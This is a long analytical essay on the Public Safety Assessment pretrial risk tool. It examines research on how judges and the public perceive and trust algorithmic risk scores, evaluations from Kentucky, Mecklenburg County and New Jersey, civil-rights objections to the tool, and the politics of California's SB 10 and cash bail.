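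When Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores at sentencing in 2016, the law professor Danielle Citron called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted". Her reason, according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), was that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. If so, disclosure may not cure overconfidence, because people would keep following a tool after learning about its flaws.

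The mythology that Faddoul and colleagues describe should shrink once someone explains the tool, whereas an aura that comes from the number itself would remain even if the full method were published. Their claim therefore holds only if people don't know what a score means, they assume that the tool is powerful, words such as "algorithm" or "AI" strengthen that assumption, and an explanation would make their belief more accurate.

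A judge who trusts the PSA and follows it closely doesn't necessarily overrate it, because the judge may still have an accurate idea of how often it is wrong. To show that someone overrates it, a researcher has to ask them how many people with a given score will miss court and compare the answer with the real number. Most of the relevant studies instead measure approval, or how far people follow advice.

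### What people know about risk scores

Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss surveyed a representative sample of 420 Californians less than a year before the state was due to replace cash bail with risk algorithms. Palo Alto University's *Bail reform*, a summary of their 2020 article, reports that participants were largely unaware that bail might change. People who haven't heard of the reform are unlikely to know what the algorithms' scores mean.

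Scurich and Krauss also asked how likely a missed hearing or new crime would have to be before a court should act on it. The typical respondent would release someone whose chance was 33 per cent or less and detain someone whose chance was 60 per cent or more, though answers varied widely.

The Kentucky rates for people with the highest scores (32 per cent for missing court and 26 per cent for a new arrest) each fall within the range that the typical Californian would accept. However, the survey asked about the chance of either event, and a person with two high scores has a greater chance of at least one. Someone who took "high risk" to mean the 60 per cent chance that they would require for detention would be guessing nearly double the actual Kentucky rate for missing court. In the Los Angeles records, 94 per cent of people with a score of 6 missed court, so the same guess would be far too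 low.

This comparison shows how a label could mislead, but not that it does. Scurich and Krauss asked what risk would justify detention, not what people think a PSA score means.

Legal professionals may not be much better informed. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports that interviews held before its survey suggested most legal professionals did not recognise tools they often used as algorithms or AI. This fits the idea that users don't understand the tools, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they overrate the tools for being AI, since most apparently don't think of them as AI.

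### What people assume about an unfamiliar tool

*Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* (Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that people assume quality when they lack information. The researchers asked 661 online workers to choose between pairs of imaginary sentencing algorithms. The descriptions varied in six ways, including the number of past defendants in the training data, the number of facts the tool considered and whether the code was public, but none mentioned accuracy. Participants tended to prefer tools trained on 500,000 or a million records, and tools with 137 factors, the number in COMPAS. The researchers call this a "big-data-effect".

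The number of factors is a poor guide to quality. Dressel and Farid found that a model using two facts predicted as well as COMPAS. It makes more sense to prefer more records, because larger samples give steadier estimates, although a large sample can't make up for badly recorded outcomes. By these participants' standards, the PSA's nine factors would seem unimpressive, but its 746,525 training cases would seem very good.

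The preference may also be shallow. In another part of the study, 231 of the participants had 15 seconds to click on boxes that revealed facts about an algorithm. They kept the box about the size of the data open longest, but the differences were small, and many seemed to click at random or in the order the boxes appeared.

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues measured how far people move towards advice. Their 1,019 participants, mostly lawyers, paralegals and police, read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers credited that second estimate at random to an algorithm, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or a survey of people like the participant. They calculated

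weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A lawyer who starts at 30 per cent, sees advice of 60 per cent and ends at 40 per cent has moved 10 of the 30 points towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.33. The table compares the results with those of a similar earlier experiment on a national sample.

| | Professionals | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the advice less than half weight | 79% | 72% |
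| Extra weight for a judge over a survey | about 12% | about 7% |
| Extra weight for an algorithm over a judge | 6% | 6% |

Everyone saw the same numbers whichever source the researchers named, so the extra weight given to the algorithm must come from how people regard algorithms. But that extra weight is small, and would move the lawyer's final estimate in the example above by at most two percentage points. On a second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the professionals' answers did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the judge.

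The researchers also gave participants some explanation of the algorithm, telling them that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had developed it from thousands of past records. A person could reasonably give such a tool a little more weight than one judge, so the result is evidence of modest trust but doesn't show that anyone expected too much. It is also weak evidence about the people who read PSA reports, because fewer than 3 per cent of the participants had worked as judges.

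In the same researchers' other experiments, the algorithm's advantage depended on the task. Participants relied on a facial-recognition algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants when deciding whether to issue a warrant. When deciding the length of a sentence, they relied on an algorithm about as much as on a judge, and less than on a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer.

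Two other papers suggest that people don't need much information to trust an algorithm. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2018) found that people trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice when forecasting political events and reoffending, even when the researchers told them that humans were just as good. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes experiments from the 1990s in which an argument persuaded people more if the researchers attributed it to an "expert system" instead of a person. The preference lasted even after participants saw the system make a mistake.

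Using an algorithm doesn't necessarily make a bail decision more convincing. Simmons gave about 580 online participants the case of a man arrested for armed robbery. Half were told that an experienced judge set bail alone, and the rest that the judge accepted the recommendation of predictive software with "a high degree of accuracy".

| Share of participants | Judge alone | Judge following software |
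|---|---|---|
| Bail of $4,000: amount about right | 29% | 35% |
| Bail of $4,000: process very fair | 59% | 50% |
| Bail of $20,000: amount about right | 51% | 49% |
| Bail of $20,000: process very fair | 52% | 53% |

The software made no consistent difference, and with fewer than 150 people in each group, even the nine-point drop in perceived fairness could be due to chance. If people saw computers as highly authoritative in court, more of them should have accepted the amount when accurate software supported it.

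### The words "algorithm" and "AI"

Researchers who study risk assessment use the word "algorithm" for fairly simple calculations. Desmarais and Zottola (2020), in *Violence Risk Assessment*, use it for tools that weight and add up a set of items, and whose users may look up what the total means by hand or by computer. The PSA's table of points fits that description. Someone who associates the word with chatbots or self-driving cars would picture something much more complicated.

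The name given to a decision-making system can affect how complex people think it is and how much they trust it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that varied only the name. The first compared ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". Its 397 participants answered questions about the system's properties and about whether systems or humans were better at tasks such as predicting reoffending. The second, with 622 participants, used different terms in stories about decisions at work, such as hiring.

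These results make the third part of the claim plausible, but nobody has tested it for the PSA. The ten terms did not include "assessment", the word in the tool's name and on its reports. A judge who reads "Public Safety Assessment" may think of a form that court staff fill in, which may not be what a voter thinks of on hearing about "bail algorithms". An experiment could give judges and voters the same nine facts and scores under different names for the tool.

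Many people may also have a fairly accurate idea of what an algorithm is. When Waggoner and colleagues asked their participants to define the word, the most common phrases described sets of rules for making calculations or solving problems, which is close to what the PSA does. The definitions showed no sign of an inflated belief in algorithms, though the participants were online workers, who probably know more about computers than most people.

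### People who distrust the tools

Surveys also find a great deal of distrust, much of it about fairness. Only 16 per cent of the Californians in Scurich and Krauss's sample thought the new system would reduce racial and economic disparities. The rest were almost evenly divided between expecting no change and expecting the system to make disparities worse.

A person can think a tool is unfair and still overrate its predictions. Pew Research Center's *Concerns over criminal risk scores focus on lack of individual focus* (2018) draws on a national survey with separate questions about effectiveness and fairness. In that survey, 54 per cent of Americans thought automated scores of people's finances would be effective, but only 32 per cent thought they would be fair. Those concerned about criminal risk scores mainly objected that the scores neglect the individual and people's ability to change.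 The low opinion of fairness in California is therefore weak evidence against the mythology claim.

*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) offers a better test. About 9,000 Americans compared pairs of imaginary decision-makers for either bail or bank loans. Each bail profile gave the crime rate for people released by mistake and the shares of white and minority defendants wrongly held in jail. When a judge was paired with an algorithm, participants chose the judge 7.6 percentage points more often, even though the two performed equally well on average. The gap was 12.7 points among Republicans and 4.5 among Democrats.

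The average doesn't show how divided participants were. When asked about the real world, about a third of those in the bail version thought algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, while about 40 per cent thought humans were better on both counts. The first group may include people who overrate algorithms, but the survey can't identify them because it had no question about how accurate participants thought algorithms were.

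The purpose of a decision also affects acceptance. Raviv (2025), in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, used experiments in a national survey to show that Americans accept algorithms more readily in decisions designed to assist people. Bail decisions can put people in jail, so Americans are less likely to accept algorithms in them.

Missing information can cause distrust. Several professionals in Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues' survey said they couldn't trust an algorithm without knowing what data it used or how its developers had built it. But participants' stated trust poorly predicted how they used the advice. One had "no idea what it's calculating" and still gave its advice slightly more weight than other sources received. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" and ignored the advice completely. Asking only about trust would misclassify both participants.

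Experience with an algorithm, like missing information about it, may make people trust it less. Simmons describes experiments in which people who watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when its mistakes were smaller than their own. Simmons expects public resistance to grow as courts use more algorithms, because failures will make the news. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) summarise the wider research as showing that people often resist algorithms that outperform humans, but sometimes rely too much on algorithms for quantitative tasks that require expertise. People could react either way to an algorithm that estimates someone's chance of missing court.

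Judges may use a score without believing in it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify stricter decisions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges in Pennsylvania mostly found a sentencing tool unhelpful, though the version they used did not show them risk scores.

### Whether an explanation helps

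Faddoul and colleagues propose publishing the statistical model, the methods behind it and the reasons for the grid. This would help experts check the tool, but people who understand how a tool works don't necessarily judge it better.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw models that gave identical predictions but differed in how many facts they used and whether their inner workings were visible. People who saw a model that used few facts and showed its workings were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

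The PSA, with its nine facts and whole-number points, is similar to the clear model in these experiments. The results suggest that a judge with the full table of weights could recalculate a score correctly and still miss that it makes no sense for the person in court. Publishing the unrounded coefficients would give that judge even more to read. The experiments did not involve bail or judges, so they are a reason to watch for this mistake in courts but not enough to predict it.

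Plain warnings have also had limited effects. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the cautions that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires on COMPAS reports with 878 people who had jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of reoffending and their confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who would reoffend. Simplifying the language or telling participants about the low accuracy of the machine's predictions made little difference.

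Participants did follow the advice less when they were given strong graphical warnings together with feedback and a reward for correct answers. But *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports that they then rejected the advice more often when it was closer to the truth, so they had become more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad.

These findings matter for the mythology claim because they show that an explanation can change what people think a score means without changing their rulings. The eight judges Yacoby and colleagues interviewed also kept their decisions after seeing which changes to a person's record would have altered the recommendation.

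The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* argues that tools should state the chance of success on release in clear, concrete terms, as Montana's report does. A 90 per cent chance of coming to court sounds better than a 10 per cent chance of missing it, but in the experiment reported in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, varying the framing and format of risk results did not change the release recommendations of people who work in pretrial courts. Reformers may still have good reasons to prefer the positive wording, such as the presumption of innocence.

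The evidence that performance figures influence people is the strongest, at least when people are choosing between decision-makers. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, an algorithm could overcome the average preference for a judge if the crime rate under it was eight percentage points lower. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) found that support for algorithms designed to reduce gaps between groups fell sharply as their accuracy fell behind. In both studies, people responded to stated performance when they had something to compare it with, which a lone score on a bail report does not provide.

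### What remains untested for the PSA

The table sets out the evidence for each part of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Evidence from other tools and general surveys | Evidence on the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know what a score means | Some support, mostly indirect | Interviews in which judges did not fully understand the tool |
| They assume it is powerful | Mixed: modest trust in advice, but an average preference for human judges | None |
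| The label adds to their belief | Good evidence that wording changes trust and perceived complexity | None |
| An explanation corrects it | Weak for warnings and visible formulas; better for performance figures | One small test with judges, which changed no decisions |

Even the general evidence is limited. Many experiments of this kind use the same COMPAS data but differ in what participants predict and how they are paid, according to *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021). In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025) describe research on what shapes decisions guided by pretrial tools as limited.

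The claim also combines several kinds of missing information. If people overrate a score because they don't know how many people with that score miss court, giving them the local rate would correct the error, but giving them the developers' coefficients or a county's reasons for its grid would not.

Researchers could test the claim directly with a fairly simple experiment, giving the same PSA report to several randomly chosen groups of judges or voters. One group would see only the scores, another would also see the table of weights, a third would get an account of how the developers derived the weights, and a fourth would get local outcome rates for other scores. Everyone would estimate how many of 100 released people with the score in the report would miss court, and researchers would compare these estimates with the county's records.

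If Faddoul and colleagues are right, the group given only the scores should guess too high, and the groups given explanations should guess more accurately. If numbers impress people however much they know, every group should guess too high. If opacity mainly makes people suspicious, the group given only the scores might guess too low. The researchers would need to repeat the test in places with different outcome rates.

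## Claims about the tool in the bail reform debate

Nobody has tested whether judges and voters overrate the PSA, but the foundation's early publicity encouraged them to. The foundation presented the tool as neutral information drawn from the largest set of pretrial records ever assembled. A judge can't learn from either claim how often a score is right. A large sample can't correct for records that reflect uneven policing, and the developers used only about half of the cases they collected. In July 2014, a year after Kentucky began using the tool, the foundation also said that the PSA had helped the state's judges reduce crime.

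### Six months of results from Kentucky

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) covers 56,866 people whom Kentucky jails booked and released between July and December 2013. Compared with the previous four years, the share of people released before trial rose from 68 to 70 per cent, and the share of released people with a new arrest fell from 10 to 8.5 per cent. The foundation described the fall in arrests as a cut in crime of "close to 15%". This is a relative reduction, equivalent to 15 fewer people arrested for every 1,000 released.

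A careful reader in 2014 could have doubted the reported reduction in arrests. Some of the cases were still open, so more arrests were likely to follow. A footnote gave a range of 10 to 15 per cent for the eventual reduction, but the first page used the top figure. There was no comparison group, so arrests might have fallen just as much without the PSA. The average of the four earlier years was also a poor baseline because it mixed two different systems. In 2011, Kentucky had made an older risk tool mandatory and advised judges against money bail for lower-risk people.

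Later figures make the claim look weaker still. The 2018 re-validation study, which covers the same six months and the following year, found new arrests in about 11 per cent of cases, more than the 10 per cent the foundation gave for the years before the PSA. The two teams may have counted arrests differently, so this doesn't show that the arrest rate rose. But the gap between their rates under the PSA, 2.5 percentage points, is larger than the improvement the foundation announced.

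The results for the violence flag differed even more between the two studies. The foundation reported that flagged people were 17 times as likely as others to have a new violent arrest.

| Kentucky | First six months (foundation) | First 18 months (2018 study) |
|---|---|---|
| New violent arrest, people with the flag | 8.6% | 3% |
| New violent arrest, people without it | 0.5% | 1% |
| Share of all new violent arrests that involved someone with the flag | about half | 18% |

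The "about half" figure is calculated from the foundation's percentages and its statement that 6 per cent of released people had the flag. Violent arrests occurred in roughly 1 per cent of all cases in both studies, so the difference is in who had the flag. The teams may have used different lists of violent offences, but the foundation's report doesn't include its list. Even on the foundation's figures, 91 of every 100 flagged people had no new violent arrest.

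The foundation also declared the tool "racially neutral". Its evidence was a chart showing the share of defendants of each race who missed a court date, were arrested again, or both, in five risk groups that Kentucky had made by adding the two PSA scores. In the lowest group, the rate was 8 per cent for one race and 11 per cent for the other. In the other four groups, the rates were within a percentage point of each other. This tests only calibration, and combining the outcomes can hide differences that run in opposite directions. The 2018 study analysed the outcomes separately and found such differences at some failure-to-appear (FTA) and new-criminal-activity (NCA) scores.

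Despite these doubts, *Reducing Crime and Unnecessary Detention*, a blog post from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, presented the six-month results as "Kentucky's Success".

### Evaluations of whole reform packages

MDRC, a non-profit research organisation, later studied several places that had adopted the PSA. Arnold Ventures paid for the work, but the researchers claimed much less than the foundation had in 2014.

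The researchers used an interrupted time series. In this method, researchers plot an outcome month by month before a reform, extend the trend to predict what would have happened without the reform, and treat the difference between the predicted and actual figures as the reform's effect. This is better than comparing two averages because it accounts for a trend that was already under way, but it can't separate the effects of two changes that a county made at the same time.

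*Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) uses 93,950 cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to compare outcomes after the county adopted the PSA in June 2014 with the earlier trend. In the paper's example of this method, the trend implied that 51 per cent of people arrested in December 2014 would initially go to jail, but 40 per cent did. Judicial officers also required money bail less often. Fewer cases ended in guilty pleas, perhaps because people who were already home did not need to plead guilty to get out of jail.

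Most of the change happened before anyone had calculated a PSA score. In Mecklenburg, a magistrate decides soon after the arrest whether to release the person or set bail. Staff prepare a PSA report only for people still in jail after that, and a judge sees it at the next hearing. So the magistrates became more lenient without seeing the PSA, and in a supplementary report Redcross and colleagues found little sign that it changed the decisions of the judges who did see it. The researchers think the effects probably came from other parts of the reform, including staff training and a general push towards release. The judges had also had scores from another risk tool since 2011, so the study can't show what happens when a court gets its first risk tool.

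Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* summarised the results as more releases with no increase in missed court dates or new crime, which agrees with the overview of the first MDRC report. In the supplement, however, new charges were slightly higher than expected from the earlier trend. The researchers couldn't tell whether the reforms caused this, because the mix of cases had also changed.

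New Jersey made a much larger set of changes on 1 January 2017. It almost eliminated money bail, adopted the PSA and a recommendation grid, allowed judges to detain people without bail, created a monitoring programme and set deadlines for hearings and trials. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019) compared the first year with a trend based on arrests from 2009 to mid-2016.

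| New Jersey, July 2017 | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 17,444 | 15,264 | −12.5% |
| Arrests on less serious charges | 10,076 | 7,409 | −26.5% |
| People booked into jail | 3,445 | 3,573 | +3.7% |
| People held 10 days or more | 1,804 | 1,150 | −36.2% |
| People held 30 days or more | 1,106 | 744 | −32.8% |

The reforms very probably caused much of the fall in long jail stays, since the fall was large and the trend before it was steady. It is less clear how much the score contributed, because other things changed too. Before 2017, people waited an average of 5.7 days in jail for a first hearing, at which the judge rarely changed their bail. Afterwards they waited 1.2 days, and courts set money bail as an initial condition only three times in the whole year. Someone who would once have stayed in jail because they couldn't pay $500 could now go home within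 two days, whatever their score, unless the prosecutor asked for detention. Police were also making fewer arrests for minor offences. In Newark, a federal agreement to reduce stop-and-frisk searches may have contributed, though the statewide pattern was similar when the researchers left out Newark's county.

APPR warns in its 2021 research summary that outcomes "should not be attributed to the PSA alone" when a place makes other changes too. But it also claims in a heading that implementing the PSA can increase releases without compromising court appearance or public safety, and the evidence under that heading is uneven. In Yakima County, Washington, the release rate rose by 38 per cent with no apparent change in missed hearings or arrests, but the study compared only 250 cases from before the reforms with 250 from after, too few to reliably detect a change of five percentage points.

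The summary describes court appearance in New Jersey as "consistently high", at 92.7 per cent before the reforms and 89.4 per cent after. Non-appearance therefore rose from 7.3 to 10.6 per cent, which is a 45 per cent increase when calculated as a relative change, like Kentucky's 15 per cent cut in crime. Neither the 45 nor the 15 per cent figure is much evidence about the PSA, but both show how easily a small change in a low rate can be reported as a large one.

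The randomised trial in Dane County isolated the effect of the PSA report, and the researchers found no significant improvement in any of the main outcomes.

### Objections to secrecy and objections to prediction

On 30 July 2018, more than 100 groups published a joint statement against replacing money bail with risk tools, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. Upturn's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), a letter from some of these groups to California's Judicial Council, says the coalition opposes any use of the tools before trial. If courts do use them, the coalition holds that the tools must never recommend detention, defence lawyers must be able to challenge them, and independent researchers must revalidate them regularly.

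The coalition also wanted the training data anonymised and made public, and documentation of which conclusions come from data and which are political or moral choices. The PSA's published weights meet only part of these demands. The case records are still private, and few courts explain the levels in their recommendation grids.

The next day the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) agreed that risk tools should be transparent and that independent researchers should validate them, though it did not offer to publish its own records or model. It replied that the PSA doesn't make decisions and only gives judges information they "can choose to consider — or not". It also said early research showed this approach could reduce detention, address racial disparities and increase public safety. The MDRC evaluations had not yet appeared, and the Kentucky report could not support a causal claim.

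In 2019, twenty-seven researchers signed an open statement about technical flaws in pretrial risk assessments (Berkman Klein Center, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, 2019), and a group of them sent a version to a court commission in Illinois. In that version, which has the same title, Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) wrote that 92 per cent of people with the violence flag in the PSA's development data had no new violent arrest. They argued that the tools can't distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, that arrest records reflect racial bias, and that technical changes can't fix either problem.

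The first of these arguments goes too far. By the letter's own figures, 8 per cent of people with the flag and 2 per cent of people without it had a new violent arrest, so the flag does separate a riskier group from a safer one, though it can't identify which eight in every hundred flagged people will be arrested. The letter's warning that a label such as "high risk" may lead judges to imagine a much higher rate is better supported. It cites a 2018 experiment on the confinement of people as sexually violent predators, in which participants guessed that one high-risk group reoffended at more than twice the true rate.

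*The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools*, an opinion article in the *New York Times* that July, summarized the case for a wider audience and called predictions of violence "more magical thinking than helpful forecasting".

The academics had said that most tools are proprietary and closed to the defence. Within days, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) pointed out in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* that the PSA's contents, scoring rules and algorithm were online. They were right about the weights, but publishing the weights doesn't explain how the developers chose them. The following year, Garrett argued in *Open Risk Assessment* that developers should also publish their data and methods.

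Their answer on racial bias is less convincing. They say the PSA doesn't rely on arrest records, because it counts convictions. But a pending charge is worth 3 points on the NCA scale and usually begins with an arrest, which may never lead to a conviction. They also treat measuring outcomes by new arrests as a flaw in how researchers study the tools, but it is part of the PSA itself, because the developers fitted the NCA weights to new arrests.

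The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit group that had promoted risk tools for years, withdrew its support on 7 February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) says the tools deepen inequality "regardless of their science, brand, or age", because the data behind them reflect structural racism. The institute admitted that it had heard similar objections about three years earlier and had not really listened. It had always opposed using scores to detain people, and now also opposed using them to set release conditions. It had previously recommended transparent tools, so more disclosure would not have kept its support.

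That November the institute explained its reasons in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). One reason concerns pending charges. In a San Francisco study of 10,753 cases, Black defendants' cases took an average of 90 days to finish and white defendants' cases took 77.5 days. A person whose case lasts longer is more likely to have a charge pending if police arrest them again, and so to get the 3 points for a pending charge, even if they are arrested no more often. Fully documenting how the tool was derived would not fix this problem.

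Another reason is that missing court is different from fleeing. The institute cites data showing that only 3 per cent of released people charged with felonies fail to appear and are still missing a year later. Someone whose bus didn't come gets the same FTA points as someone who left the state. The institute also reports that 73 per cent of counties with a risk tool used it to decide whether to release or detain people. The foundation and its critics both say a score should not settle that decision.

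Upturn adds the legal objection that a judge must find that no release conditions would be enough before detaining someone, and a risk score doesn't establish this. Upturn describes the scores as estimates of risk without any help or supervision, which isn't quite right for the PSA, because its developers used records of people released under whatever conditions courts had set. Still, records from such a mix of conditions are little help in predicting how one person would behave with text reminders and a weekly phone call. Upturn also argues that tools built on old records will overestimate risk once a county introduces such help. This is one possible reason people with high FTA scores missed court less often in practice than in the apparent training data.

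The table shows how few of these objections the foundation could meet by publishing the PSA's derivation.

| Objection | Made by | Would publishing the derivation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The defence can't inspect the tool and its data | Upturn; Barabas and colleagues | Largely, if the data came with it |
| Criminal records reflect biased policing and prosecution | Pretrial Justice Institute; Barabas and colleagues | No |
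| Violence is too rare to predict for one person | Barabas and colleagues; Pretrial Justice Institute | No |
| Most people who miss court are not fleeing | Upturn; Pretrial Justice Institute | No; courts would have to record the difference |
| Old records ignore the effect of new support | Upturn | No; it takes newer records |

Disclosure could still help critics measure some of these problems. For example, if the foundation published the number of cases from each dataset, critics could see which police forces' arrests most influenced the weights.

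Some campaigners had little interest in better documentation. Community Justice Exchange (2019) published a guide for local organisers on whether and how to target pretrial risk tools in campaigns to end pretrial incarceration. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *Pretrial Justice Institute shifts position on pretrial RATs* publicised the institute's reversal. Mapping Pretrial Injustice is a community-run database that is critical of the tools.

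Bail agents, who earn fees when courts set money bail, welcomed the Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal on risk assessments for different reasons. Professional Bondsmen of Texas began its 2020 blog post, *Pretrial Justice Institute Reverses Course, Now Opposes Use of Risk Assessments*, by remarking that algorithms were supposed to fix all the ills of the bail system. The institute's statement also opposed secured money bonds, which bail agents sell.

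### California's SB 10 and Proposition 25

Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which became law in California in 2018, would have ended money bail and required courts to sort arrested people by risk, with each county choosing its own tool. Civil rights groups and bail agents took the same side in a statewide vote on SB 10.

The bill initially had more support from reformers. The day after the coalition published its statement, the ACLU of California said that SB 10 was consistent with it, according to an article on the Rosenberg Foundation's website. Legislators then changed the bill. Earlier versions required tools to distinguish people who deliberately avoid court from those who miss a date for other reasons, and required tests for racial and gender bias. Upturn complains that the final law contained neither requirement. SPUR (2020), a California policy group, says the amendments pushed many advocates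 to oppose the law and eventually to join the bail industry in trying to repeal it.

SB 10 allowed only "validated" tools but left the Judicial Council to define validation later, so critics could reasonably doubt that many tools would qualify. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* listed ten "largely unfulfilled" requirements that courts should address before using such tools further.

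One of the safeguards dropped from an earlier draft required tools to be equally accurate for all racial groups. Upturn wanted it restored, although its own letter cites the proof that calibration and equal error rates can't always go together. The PSA's FTA score would have failed in Kentucky if "equally accurate" meant an equal ability to rank people, but the PSA would have come much closer to passing if it meant that the same score should carry the same risk.

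The law never took effect, because opponents forced a referendum on it, Proposition 25, in November 2020. Local News Matters' *Replacing cash bail* (2020) reported that supporters presented the law as ending an unjust system, while opponents presented it as handing judges' authority to an algorithm.

Supporters talked mostly about money. According to Reason Foundation's *California Ballot Initiative Analysis* (2020), they argued that wealthy people could buy their release however dangerous they were, while poorer people stayed in jail on minor charges. Opponents warned of government bureaucrats using unproven "computer algorithms".

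The law's opponents agreed on little else. Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020) quotes the head of a defence lawyers' association, who feared that clients would stay in jail because of an algorithm "that can't be trusted". Human Rights Watch objected to racially biased tools and to the power the law gave judges. More than two dozen sheriffs also opposed the law, and one defended cash bail as an important way to make sure people return to court.

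The California Secretary of State's official voter guide included a calmer explanation by the state's Legislative Analyst, who wrote that the tools add up points for traits such as being young or having missed court several times. This describes the PSA's method well, but it omits how often people with a high total miss court or are arrested.

The warning about algorithms was exaggerated but had some basis. SB 10 left many decisions to judges, and under the draft rules they could not detain anyone on a score alone unless SB 10 required it. But they also had to give the score "significant weight", a phrase the rules did not define.

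Much of the evidence in the campaign concerned tools other than the PSA. SPUR, for instance, cited a study of COMPAS that covered about 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. By the Pretrial Justice Institute's count, four Californian counties used COMPAS in 2020, only two used the PSA, and another 35 used tools from Virginia or Ohio. The word "algorithm" was applied both to COMPAS, whose formula was secret, and to the PSA, whose points table was public.

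About 56 per cent of voters rejected the law, so cash bail stayed in place. Most Californian courts and counties already used risk tools, according to the voter guide, and the result didn't require them to stop, so voting no didn't keep algorithms out of bail hearings. The PSA later spread in the state, and a 2024 Judicial Council report listed eight counties that used it.

### Arguments and politics in 2025 and 2026

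The tool's promoters now describe it more modestly. In 2014 the foundation wrote about judges cutting crime. By July 2026, APPR described pretrial assessments as estimates of how likely people are to come to court and remain "arrest-free". This description is closer to what the PSA measures, and it emphasizes success, as the 2018 coalition had asked.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights still opposes risk tools. It wants courts to end secured money bail and release most accused people without using the tools. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, an article that grew out of an open letter to the Pretrial Justice Institute, defends the tools against charges of poor accuracy, racial bias and increased detention. It argues that their benefits depend on courts using the results.

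Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the PSA with. Desmarais and colleagues compare a score with a hurried judge who relies on instinct and sets cash bail. The Pretrial Justice Institute compares it with a system that releases nearly everyone, helps them get to court and holds full hearings for a few serious charges. A moderately accurate score could improve on the hurried judge's decisions but add little to a system that already releases nearly everyone, so both sides can accept the same validation figures and still disagree about whether a county should use the tool.

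Courts are still adopting the PSA, though APPR's list of users doesn't show how many have dropped it.

The political debate over bail has meanwhile returned to cash bail. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against cashless bail. He told the attorney general to list states and cities that had largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and federal agencies to look for funding they could withhold from those places.

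The order concerns money bail, not risk scores, and courts use the PSA whether or not they rely on cash bail. New Jersey uses it with almost no cash bail, whereas Dane County's grid recommended cash for people with high scores. Harris County, Texas, uses the PSA alongside a cashless policy for misdemeanours. A county that brought back cash bail to protect its federal funding could keep the PSA's scores unchanged. But it would have to ignore APPR's advice to leave money out of the grid, and some people with low scores would again stay in jail because they couldn't pay.
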